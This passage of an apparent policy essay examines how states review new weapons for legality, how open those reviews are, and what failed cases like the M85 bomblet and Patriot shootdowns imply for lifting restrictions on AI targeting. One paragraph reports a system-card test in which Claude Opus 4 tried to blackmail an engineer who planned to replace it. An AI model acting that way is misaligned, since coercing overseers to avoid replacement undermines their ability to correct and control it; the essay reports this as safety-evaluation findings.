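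The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) relies instead on the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war, as Goussac and Liivoja do. This argument is better than the one from custom because it does not depend on counting reviews. But it would not help outsiders much, since the Pentagon could keep all its reviews secret even if international law required it to hold them.

### Procedure, outcome and reasoning

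A state can be open about how it reviews weapons, what it decided, or why. Most states that hold reviews are fairly open about their procedures. The answers that Boulanin and Verbruggen collected describe who sits on the Dutch commission, what the German file must contain and when Swiss reviews begin. A reader can judge from these answers whether a procedure is sensible, but a state can have a good procedure on paper and still review weapons carelessly.

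The outcomes of reviews are harder to learn. Sweden is the most open of the four states that describe their rules on access in any detail. Anyone may ask to see the weapons delegation's record of decisions and its unclassified papers, under Sweden's general principle of public access to official documents. The delegation also reviews weapons for the police and the coast guard, and those papers are presumably easier to get than a file on a new missile. A journalist who asked about the armed drone might learn that the delegation had approved it, but would probably not get the trial results.

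In New Zealand, members of the public can use a 1982 law to request official information, which may include weapons reviews. But by 2017 the defence force had been keeping a record of its reviews for no more than about a decade, so a request about an older weapon might produce nothing.

The Dutch commission shows its opinions only to government employees who need to know, because the opinions contain operational details and manufacturers' data. Belgium does not classify its reviews but also restricts them to people who need to know, so military secrets cannot be the whole reason for keeping reviews from the public. The usual confidentiality of legal advice is a weaker reason when the advice concerns a weapon that soldiers will use in public view.

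Outsiders can sometimes infer the outcome of a review. New Zealand's legal director has to approve a weapon before it enters service, so a weapon that soldiers are carrying has presumably passed. The same inference works for the Netherlands, but it misses the most useful information, which is the conditions attached to nearly every Dutch approval. Someone who sees a drone on parade cannot tell, for example, whether the commission cleared it for towns or only for open country.

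Outsiders can rarely tell when a weapon has failed its review. A weapon that never enters service may have failed, cost too much or lost out to a rival product. The ICRC recommends that a state consider telling others when a weapon fails, but the group Article 36 found no evidence that any state had done so. It also found a lack of evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. This could mean that reviewers are too lenient or that they stop bad weapons early without saying so, and nobody outside the ministries can tell which.

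Outsiders also can't see decisions that a review is unnecessary. The UK government says that when British reviewers conclude that equipment is not a weapon and needs no review, they write a "non-review" to record why. This could be the most important decision for a general-purpose model. A ministry might reasonably decide that a model for summarising reports is not a weapon, but the public could not know whether it reconsidered when an intelligence unit started using the model to rank targets.

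The reasoning in a review is the hardest part for outsiders to see and would be the most useful to them. British lawyers list in footnotes the documents they relied on, including records of trials, live firings and computer models, so that later readers can see the basis for each conclusion. From such a review, an engineer could notice that all the drone's trials took place in good weather. Britain has published a description of this practice, but it does not routinely publish the reviews. In urgent cases, its lawyers may give their advice orally at first and write it down later, so until then even a reader with security clearance has nothing to check.

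### Opinions that governments have released

Some complete reviews have become public. Several of the best known are American, even though the United States told SIPRI that it classifies its records. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, wrote a number of opinions that the Army released or printed in its legal journal.

In October 1990 he considered whether Army snipers could use a type of target-shooting bullet with a tiny opening at its tip. A declaration of 1899 bans bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, as hollow-point hunting bullets do. The United States never joined that declaration but has largely followed it. Parks reasoned roughly as follows:

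1. The law forbids bullets that cause unnecessary suffering, so the question is what this bullet does and what it is for, and the mere presence of a hole does not settle it.
2. The opening is much smaller than the one in a hunting bullet. It results from the way the manufacturer shapes the bullet to make it fly accurately, and it is not there to make the bullet expand.
3. The bullet may break up in the body, but so do many ordinary military bullets, and the wounds are similar.
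4. A more accurate bullet gives a sniper a better chance of hitting the intended target and nobody else.
5. Snipers may therefore use it.

A reader can check nearly all of this. The declaration is public, and anyone can look up how other armies have interpreted it. Civilians can buy the bullet, measure its opening and fire it into gelatine. A critic could also dispute the reasoning, for example by arguing that a designer's intent to improve accuracy doesn't make a soldier's wound any less severe.

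Parks's opinion on lasers, which the Army published in 1988, shows why it is useful to see the reasoning behind a review. The Army's lawyers concluded that using lasers against people would be lawful, even though the lasers might blind them. Opponents of such weapons knew which argument they had to answer, and in 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind. If readers had known only that the lasers passed a legal review, they would have had much less to respond to. In 1997 the Army also published a review of combat shotguns, in which Parks explained why he thought a 1918 German protest against American shotguns was mistaken.

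These opinions are weak evidence about American reviews in general. The Army chose which ones to print, and an opinion that reassures snipers about their ammunition is easy to release. The opinions also concern fairly simple weapons. A bullet behaves much the same in a laboratory as on a battlefield, whereas a drone's errors depend on the model, the weather and the enemy. Civilians also cannot buy the drone to test it. No government seems to have released a full review of an autonomous weapon.

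### What AI developers publish

AI companies tell the public more about their tests than defence ministries do. When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. The cards can run to more than a hundred pages and sometimes contain results that embarrass the company.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is a good example. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at an invented company and read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic also had an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, test an early version of the model, and published Apollo's advice not to release that version. A defence ministry would be very unlikely to publish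 a consultant's advice against fielding its new drone.

Anyone with an account can also check some of a system card's claims by asking the finished model questions like those in the developer's tests, and researchers often do. They cannot repeat every test, because developers withhold many of the prompts and early versions of the model, but customers could still catch a company that greatly exaggerated its model's reliability.

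The developer still decides what to test and what to release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its card some weeks later. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to report error rates on tasks such as telling a bus from a tank.

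Weapons reviewers have less freedom than AI companies to choose the question they answer. Article 36 requires them to determine whether the weapon's use would be unlawful, and they cannot substitute a question on which the weapon would do better. Outsiders therefore know what question a weapons review addressed but usually see none of its data, whereas a system card gives them plenty of data on questions the company chose. A decision to lift Anthropic's restriction would need a question set by someone outside the company and results that outsiders can read.

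The openness of system cards also depends on the model being a commercial product. Anthropic does not appear to have published a card for Claude Gov, the version it made for defence and intelligence agencies. If Anthropic found a future model reliable enough to choose targets, that model would probably run on classified networks, and its most relevant trials would take place on military ranges. The company would then be asking the public to accept its judgement on evidence no easier to see than a Dutch commission's opinion.

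### What needs to stay secret

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. An enemy would exploit any weakness the trials revealed, and knowing the conditions on a weapon's use can help an enemy just as much. If an army announced that its drones never attack within 200 metres of a house, enemy crews would park beside houses, putting the people who live there in more danger.

This is a good reason to hide particular weaknesses and distances, but it does not justify permanent secrecy or hiding whether a review took place. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so a ministry could release much of the evidence on a model some time after retiring it, provided it first checked that the successor did not share the same faults.

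The second reason that both the Dutch and the Americans give for secrecy is to protect manufacturers' data. A company may fairly want to hide how it built or trained a model, since rivals could copy it. The model's failure rate over open desert would not help a rival build anything, but it might well help a rival win sales, which is probably why some vendors would object to releasing it. States have a similar worry: the ICRC reported that a Russian lawyer at the 2016 meeting mentioned governments that fear legal reviews could harm their arms exports, and argued that reviews were in those governments' interest too. The United States already gives some information from a review to a foreign country that buys the weapon, so a foreign ministry can learn things about an American weapon that American voters cannot.

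Lawyers also write more frankly when they expect only their client to read the result. A reviewer who expected press coverage might leave out a doubt or raise it with the minister by telephone. The Dutch practice of warning an armed service before a refusal depends on this privacy, and it probably stops some bad weapons with little fuss. But privacy also protects lazy reasoning. A ministry could keep drafts and internal arguments private and still publish the final opinion, as courts publish judgments but not the judges' notes to each other.

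### Partial remedies

If a ministry set a maximum failure rate for each kind of terrain before the trials, the easiest improvement would be to publish those limits. Outsiders would then know the standard without learning how the drone performed, and they would notice if the ministry later relaxed it.

After the trials, the ministry could release a summary with the sensitive parts removed. For the drone, the summary might include the model version, the kinds of target and terrain the reviewers approved, the number of trials, and whether the drone met the published limit. The ministry could also disclose whether the reviewers agreed. Belgium's commission normally decides unanimously, and when it cannot, its advice to the chief of defence includes the different opinions. The public would learn a lot from knowing that two of six members had voted against a weapon, even without their reasons.

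An official could remove embarrassing material by calling it sensitive. California's law on AI reports partly addresses this by requiring a company to describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator who later gained access could compare the redacted and full versions. Weapons ministries could easily adopt the same rule.

Legislators with security clearances can see more than a summary. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons must now cover legal reviews, so members of the defence committees should be able to ask what evidence supported an approval. They can cut a programme's funding if the answer is poor. But they employ few engineers, often cannot tell voters what they have read, and depend on the Pentagon to describe its reviews fully.

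Other states' reviewers have more of the right expertise. Britain held the first international forum on weapons reviews in 2015, where 14 states compared methods among themselves and then met academics and arms companies in open sessions. The ICRC brought 13 countries together in Australia in 2018. The Netherlands has been among the keenest supporters of such exchanges. In 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a paper on national reviews to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, and in 2020 the Netherlands repeated its call for transparency.

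The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) covers ten years of government submissions to the UN group and finds that states' positions on legal reviews had hardly developed. Experts who met in Sydney in 2023 produced 30 elements of possible good practice, and the article suggests a permanent mechanism for exchanging information. Such exchanges mostly attract states that already review their weapons, and they deal mainly with methods. The ICRC said in 2016 that it wanted states to share their processes but not necessarily their outcomes. Its April 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, went a little further and encouraged states to share the substance of their findings "to the extent feasible".

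Peer exchange would be a much better check if reviewers read one another's files. Inside the Pentagon, lawyers in one service already often share a review with those in another and ask whether they agree. Allies that buy the same drone could do the same. A Dutch reviewer with access to the American file could see, for example, that the trials had left out snow, and would have a strong reason to say so because Dutch soldiers might have to use the drone in Norway. The public would still not see the file, but it could learn that a second government had read the evidence and reached its own conclusion. Allies can miss the same problems, though, and a small country that depends on American weapons may hesitate to announce that one of them is unreliable.

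## Cases in which weapons reviews and tests failed

Outsiders usually learn that a weapon's review or testing failed only after the weapon has harmed people it was not meant to harm and an inquiry or a bomb-disposal team has worked out why. In five cases, the public record is detailed enough to identify the step that failed, or at least the point in dispute. None of these weapons ran on a modern AI model, although one, the Patriot air defence system, relied on a computer to classify targets for its crew.

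Lawyers were to blame for fewer of these failures than one might expect. The table sorts the cases by type.

| Weapon | What went wrong | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| M85 cluster bomblet | Trials did not represent combat | None described in the main investigation |
| Patriot, Iraq 2003 | The army used it in conditions that did not suit its design | None mentioned in the published inquiries |
| Raufoss 12.7 mm ammunition | Experts disagreed about the test method | Several states approved it |
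| CHARM 3 tank round | Britain could not show that it had held a review | Approved late, in 2012 |
| Blinding lasers | States changed the law after the review | US Army approved them in 1988 |

### The M85 bomblet: unrepresentative trials

Cluster bomblets that fail to explode on landing can kill people for years afterwards. The M85 is an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams, and an artillery shell carries 49 of them. It has a self-destruct mechanism, a slow-burning fuse meant to set the bomblet off a few seconds after landing if the main fuse fails. Manufacturers and armies claimed that fewer than 1 per cent of M85s failed. When states began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that had such a mechanism or met a similar limit on failure rates.

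*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) checked the claim against what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the bomblets in 2006. A bomb-disposal consultancy, Norway's defence research establishment and the mine-clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid carried out the study together. Its funder, the Norwegian government, was not neutral, because it had started the treaty talks.

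Israel had not disclosed how many shells it fired at each place, so the researchers worked out the number by counting the large parts, such as the empty casing, that each shell leaves on the ground. They multiplied the number of shells by 49, the number of bomblets in each, and searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil for unexploded bomblets. In one group of olive groves, three shells had opened normally and 17 of their 147 bomblets had failed.

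| Source of the figure | Bomblets | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption, Iraq 2003 | – | – | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trials 2006, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian trials 2006, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

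The Lebanese samples are small, and they probably exaggerate the problem. The team chose its sites from a list of places where people had reported unexploded bomblets, so it would never have heard of a shell whose bomblets all worked. At another site, a clearance group making a quick visit estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent, though it expected a full search to find more. On the other hand, the researchers left out shells that had not opened properly. Three of those at the third site left 43 duds from 147 bomblets.

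The choice of sites seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A failure rate of 1 per cent would leave about one dud for every two shells fired, but the shells at the three Lebanese sites left about five duds each.

The evidence from Iraq is weaker. British guns fired 102,802 M85s there in 2003, of which about 760 would have failed at the assumed rate of 0.74 per cent. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total. This estimate rests on one man's memory rather than a survey, but if he was right, British commanders who weighed the likely harm to civilians before firing were using a failure rate at least five times too low.

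The Norwegian trials were careful by the standards of the time, and sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. But the gunners fired onto a flat field of sand and gravel, and hard ground is ideal for a fuse that works on impact. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the self-destruct mechanism, so the trials barely tested it, and it failed in nine of those 35. The overall failure rate was 1.11 per cent, and it would have been 1.38 per cent without the mechanism. The mechanism was supposed to make the M85 acceptable, but it made very little difference in the trials, and they did not show how it would perform in mud, snow or an orchard.

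The 1.11 per cent average also combined different results for two propellant charges. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets as they leave it. The M85 met a 1 per cent limit only at the lower charge. Longer-barrelled Israeli, British, German and Swiss guns could use an even larger charge, which the Norwegian guns could not fire.

Soft ground does not explain what happened in Lebanon. The soil at the sites was mostly hard, the Israeli crews were under little pressure, and King and colleagues call the conditions favourable. They do not work out how much each cause contributed to the failures. When a dud is found fully armed, both its main fuse and its self-destruct mechanism have failed. This was true of only 9 of the 104 duds in Norway, but of about half of the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon. The trials had therefore failed to predict both the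 number of failures and the mix of causes. The researchers suspect that the armed duds had faulty explosive components. The main fuse and the self-destruct mechanism share a detonator, so if it is faulty, neither can work.

Officials then presented the results as stronger evidence than they were. In 2004 Norway announced a limit of 1 per cent for all climates and terrain, but trials on gravel could not show that the limit was met in all those conditions. The British defence ministry combined a 2.3 per cent result from a trial in Norway with a 0.74 per cent result from acceptance tests of new ammunition, and reported 1.9 per cent.

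Still, Norway's limit did some good. After the press reported disappointing earlier results, the defence minister ordered the 2006 trials. The failure rate was 1.11 per cent, just above the 1 per cent limit, and the government prolonged its moratorium on the stockpile. Without a limit set in advance, it could easily have accepted that result.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has no exemption for bomblets with a low failure rate, but the argument for one has since returned. Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study with a *Notice of Re Release*, which cites Lithuania's September 2024 decision to leave the treaty and rejects claims that any such bomblet could achieve a failure rate of 1 per cent in combat.

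A good result on a test range should not be enough to end an AI restriction. The M85 apparently did ten times worse in war than in tests, but a model could do a little worse or a hundred times worse, and a judge who has only the range results can't know which. The judge should therefore ask for trials in the conditions most likely to cause errors, with separate results for each condition, because an average can conceal the one setting in which the weapon is dangerous.

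Any backup also needs its own trials. Suppose engineers add a second model to check the targets that the first one picks. If the first is right 99 times in 100, ordinary trials will include too few mistakes to show reliably how often the second catches them. The engineers would have to collect many cases in which the first model is wrong and test the second on them. Two models trained on similar data may also fail together, as the M85's two fuses did.

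A percentage can also make a large harm look small. Israel reportedly fired about four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon. If only 1 per cent had failed, 40,000 unexploded bomblets would still have been left in fields and gardens. An army that launched 100,000 autonomous attacks with a 1 per cent error rate would attack the wrong target a thousand times.

### Patriot in Iraq: a war that did not match the design

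The American Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened:

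1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that such a missile was coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent a coded radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as a friend. It received no reply.
4. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

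Several faults had to coincide. The computer's criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not display the fault. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what else was in the sky.

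The US Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the battery's crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

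In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Less is public about this case, but a December 2004 Washington Post report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a military investigation that traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the secretary of defence independent advice, examined both losses and put more weight on the system than on its operators. Its full report is classified, but the public summary identifies three weaknesses. The encrypted identification system "performed very poorly". Patriot batteries, other radars and command aircraft did not share enough data, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was also poorly suited to this war.

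Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which most of what approaches a battery is hostile and a crew that hesitates may die. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill friendly aircrew.

Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on whether it is calculated per flight or per engagement. Two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which fits a total of two aircraft and nine missiles. An official defending the system could truthfully cite the smaller figure, but the Army called the larger one unacceptable.

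Patriot did very well by the measure its designers cared about most. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success. Tests against ballistic missiles alone would have given little warning of the danger Patriot posed to aircraft.

Blaming a legal review for this would be unfair. The Pentagon's lawyers presumably reviewed Patriot, though there is no mention of a review in either published inquiry. A review would probably not have caught the problem, since a crew can aim Patriot at a particular object and the weapon is therefore not inherently indiscriminate. The rules on distinguishing targets also exist to protect civilians, not an army's own pilots.

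Testing had partly worked, since many training exercises had already revealed how badly the identification system performed. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. This case therefore involves a second type of failure, in which people find a fault but do not fix it.

The mismatch between the design and the war has a close equivalent in AI. The armed drone in the earlier example hit civilian vehicles in half of its attacks when one vehicle in ten was a tank. On a road with one tank and 99 civilian vehicles, the same drone would make about eleven attacks, ten of them on civilian vehicles. If a company or a regulator lifts a restriction because of trial results, the permission should specify the mix of targets and bystanders in those trials and end when that mix changes.

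The Tornado case also bears on Amodei's demand for proper oversight. Patriot had human oversight in the sense that a crew could have held its fire. But operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. A soldier who sees an icon for an incoming missile, has a minute to act and has learned to trust the machine will usually fire. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training together. If human approval is part of the condition for ending a restriction, the trials should measure how often operators reject a wrong target when the model has assigned high confidence to it.

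Someone must also have a duty to act on bad results, or more testing may only identify more faults without getting them fixed. For example, a restriction could return automatically when trials or exercises reveal a serious fault, and stay in force until engineers repair it.

### Raufoss ammunition: a disputed method

In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of mostly European states renounced "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that is explosive or carries inflammable substances, as quoted by Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies. The states were concerned about musket balls that burst inside soldiers whom an ordinary wound would have disabled.

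The Raufoss multipurpose projectile weighs about 43 grams and contains both an explosive and an incendiary charge. Armies fire it from heavy machine guns and large sniper rifles, mainly at helicopters and light armoured vehicles. It is designed to pierce the metal skin and then burst inside, throwing fragments into the engine and fuel system. Read literally, the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration would ban it, because the declaration prohibits explosive or incendiary projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams. But armies have used small explosive and incendiary rounds since the First World War, particularly in aircraft, and few now treat the weight limit as binding.

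A narrower rule matters more. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, part of an ICRC study of customary law, conclude that the law forbids "the anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body". The United States has disputed that rule. Even those who accept it need to find out what the projectile does when it hits a person before they can apply it.

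In 1998 the ICRC fired some into blocks of glycerine soap, a common stand-in for flesh, and concluded that they could explode in the body. The fullest account of what followed comes from Parks, the US Army lawyer who had earlier approved the sniper bullet. He was anything but a bystander. He wrote the American legal reviews that approved the Raufoss round in 1998 and 2000, and he led the American delegation in the dispute. He makes four main objections to the ICRC's tests:

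- Flesh stretches as a fast bullet passes and then springs back, while soap keeps the hole at its widest. An ordinary bullet of the same calibre would have left a similar cavity, but the ICRC fired none for comparison.
- Each block was 50 centimetres thick, and an average man is about 30. Three blocks in a row were like five men standing one behind another.
- The ICRC tested the projectile at full speed from 100 metres, although it is meant mainly for targets 500 to 1,500 metres away.
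- The ammunition was old. The makers had replaced its oversensitive explosive with a more stable one in 1997.

Experts from the four countries that manufactured the round (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) demanded new tests, which took place at a Swiss range in September 1999. ICRC staff observed. The testers fired at reduced speed to imitate a range of 500 metres. According to Parks, no projectile exploded in soap or in ballistic gelatine, which behaves more like flesh. The government experts said the results supported their view that the round would not explode in soft tissue at its intended ranges.

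The Swiss report raised the possibility that the explosive had begun to burn late in six of eighteen shots, after the projectile had passed through the equivalent of three men, and early in two shots fired at full speed. In 2004 a Norwegian defence researcher attributed the marks in the soap to gas from a small incendiary charge in the projectile's nose and called the Swiss conclusion wrong.

The ICRC continued to press its case with governments in a 2001 paper, *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration*. According to Parks, the paper claimed that half of the shots in the two series had exploded, which he calls wholly at odds with the tests. But the Swiss report contains eight possible cases, which would be 44 per cent of the eighteen shots if all eight were among them. The ICRC's figure looks more plausible if late burning counts as an explosion. Parks would not count it,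 partly because a projectile that burns after leaving the body does the wounded man no extra harm.

The dispute over soap hid a disagreement about the legal standard. The government experts held that a munition would be illegal if its designers meant it to detonate on hitting flesh. According to Parks, the ICRC held that the declaration forbade the round if a single one might explode in a body under any circumstances. No experiment could have satisfied both sides, because one explosion in a long series of tests would have settled the question for the ICRC, while even a few would not have mattered much to the government experts.

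Parks is right about the missing comparison, which is a serious flaw because without it nobody can tell which part of the damage the explosive caused. His objection to the range is much weaker. He writes that neither law nor doctrine prohibits soldiers from intentionally using the round against people, and some of those people will be 100 metres away. Reviewers ought to test any use that is lawful and foreseeable. The age of the ammunition helps his case for the newer version, but it also means that armies had spent years buying a version whose explosive he calls overly sensitive.

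Parks (2010), in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition*, also argued that the ICRC should not have judged the matter at all, because the legality of weapons is the exclusive responsibility of governments, which negotiate the treaties and fight the wars. Even if that is right, every expert with a say in the new tests came from a country that made the round. Opponents of a weapon can run skewed tests too. Parks notes that the Germans who condemned British expanding bullets in 1899 had tested hunting ammunition in a rifle of a different calibre.

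Governments sided with the manufacturers. At a UN weapons conference in December 2001, Norway declared that the ammunition fully complied with international law, and no government disagreed, according to Parks. Maresca (2002), an ICRC lawyer, writes in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the final declaration at least referred to the issue, but states agreed to no new restriction. Australia and Belgium also approved the ammunition in their own reviews, and by 2006 more than two dozen countries had it. It is therefore not established that these reviews reached the wrong answer, but the attempt to settle the matter by testing failed.

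The same thing could easily happen with an AI restriction. Suppose Claude picks the wrong target too often in Anthropic's trials but not in the Pentagon's. The Pentagon could say that Anthropic tested an old version on unrealistic images, and Anthropic could say that the Pentagon left towns out of its trials. Each objection might be right, and each side would have a motive for making it.

The two sides would do better to agree on the method before anyone knows the results. They would need to fix the model version, the places and distances, and the older weapon or group of soldiers used for comparison. Someone who neither makes nor buys the weapon would need to run the trials. Most of all, the two sides would need to agree on how many errors are tolerable. If one side will accept a low error rate and the other will accept none, more trials will not end their disagreement, because it is one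 of principle.

### CHARM 3: a missing review

CHARM 3 is a British tank round that pierces thick armour with a long dart of depleted uranium, a very dense metal left over from making nuclear fuel. The metal is slightly radioactive and chemically toxic, and campaigners have long worried about its effects on people and soil after a war. British tanks fired such rounds in Iraq in 2003.

Ministers told Parliament that the round had passed an Article 36 review. The defence ministry later had to correct this because it could not show that the review had taken place. It then carried out a review and concluded in 2012 that British forces could use the round lawfully.

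The late approval suggests that an earlier review might well have approved the weapon too. But the ministry had used the weapon in a war without being able to prove that it had reviewed it, and Parliament had relied on a wrong assurance. This happened in one of the few countries with an established review procedure, and it became known only because people outside the ministry kept asking about one round.

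A false assurance of this kind can be an honest mistake. In a large ministry, an official who knows that all weapons go through review may assume that this one did, and a minister will repeat what the official says. The same could happen when a company or a defence department announces that a model has passed its assessment. Anyone who relies on such an announcement should ask for the assessment's date, the model version, the use it covered and the signatory's name. None of these details would help an enemy. If nobody can produce them, the restriction should stay in force until somebody carries out the assessment.

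### Blinding lasers: a change in the law

The US Army's 1988 opinion in favour of lasers started from the fact that the law allows soldiers to kill their enemies. Many lawful weapons also blind people, for example when shell fragments hit their eyes. The Army's lawyers saw no sense in allowing those weapons while forbidding a soldier to aim a laser at an enemy who might lose his sight. They also did not think blindness was worse than other injuries that soldiers risk in battle.

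Parks made a similar comparison in his 2010 speech, but about rifle bullets. He noted that the law lets armies burn enemy soldiers with napalm or leave them quadriplegic with a mine. He acknowledged that this can make its ban on unnecessary suffering look contradictory, but he thought the standard still worked.

Others, including the ICRC and Sweden, campaigned for a ban on blinding lasers, arguing that permanent blindness is an exceptionally cruel injury that an army does not need to inflict. In 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and that October states adopted a protocol against them. According to Maresca, the protocol prohibits both the use and the transfer of these weapons. It originally applied only to wars between states, but in 2001 its members agreed to extend it to civil wars. The United States joined in 2009.

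The 1988 opinion was probably a fair reading of the law at the time, though critics can argue that it misjudged unnecessary suffering from the start. Its defenders can argue that states needed a new treaty precisely because the old rules did not clearly forbid these weapons. A reviewer has to apply the law as it stands, and Article 36 does not require predicting the next treaty.

States banned blinding lasers on principle, even though lawyers had already cleared the technology. No trial would have changed that outcome, because a laser that reliably blinded everyone its operator aimed at would have been a more effective weapon, which would have strengthened the case for the ban.

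The law could also change after an AI weapon passes its tests. Suppose Anthropic lifted its restriction because trials showed that Claude could choose targets reliably, and states then adopted a treaty banning machines from selecting people as targets, as the ICRC wants. The trial results would still be correct, but they would no longer justify the use. A Pentagon contract allowing any lawful use would automatically exclude this use if the ban bound the United States. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, as it did for years with blinding lasers, only its own policy or the vendor's terms could prevent the use. A company could prepare by keeping a contractual right to restore its restriction when other states outlaw the use.

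## How much testing would show that a model is reliable enough

A company, an army and a regulator could all promise to abide by trial results and still disagree about how many trials are enough. For simple cases, statistics gives a fairly exact number, which is hard but not impossible to reach. But the standard calculation rests on assumptions that fit light bulbs much better than they fit a language model used in war.

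### Reliable at what

The claim that Claude is reliable is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies one task, one setting, one version of the model and a standard. For the small armed drone that hunts armoured vehicles, the claim might be that a particular version of the model, over open desert in daylight, picks something other than an armoured vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. If the army moves the drone to a town or installs the next version of the model, the claim changes and needs new evidence. Measuring the error rate per attack also matters, because Patriot's rate of friendly fire looked tiny per flight and enormous per engagement.

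The standard can be a fixed failure rate, as in this example, or a comparison with trained people. A comparison is easier to defend to the public, but it requires testing the people in the same conditions and with the same targets as the model. It also takes many trials. Suppose drone crews and the model both choose wrongly 2 per cent of the time. An army would need about 2,400 trials of each to have a four-in-five chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model is at most one percentage point worse than the crews.

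Comparisons with people can still be informative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from her organisation, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them top its general index of AI capabilities. Office work has little in common with choosing targets, but a company could not prove that its model matched trained soldiers by citing general benchmarks either.

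### Counting clean trials

Suppose the drone makes n trial attacks without a mistake. The largest failure rate that is still believable follows in four steps:

1. Call the true failure rate p, and assume the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of p at which such a clean run would be unlikely, with a chance of only 5 per cent: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
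3. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an army that runs 100 trials without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the model's failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if one fails.

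| Failures in the trials | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The amount of testing needed grows quickly for rare disasters. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

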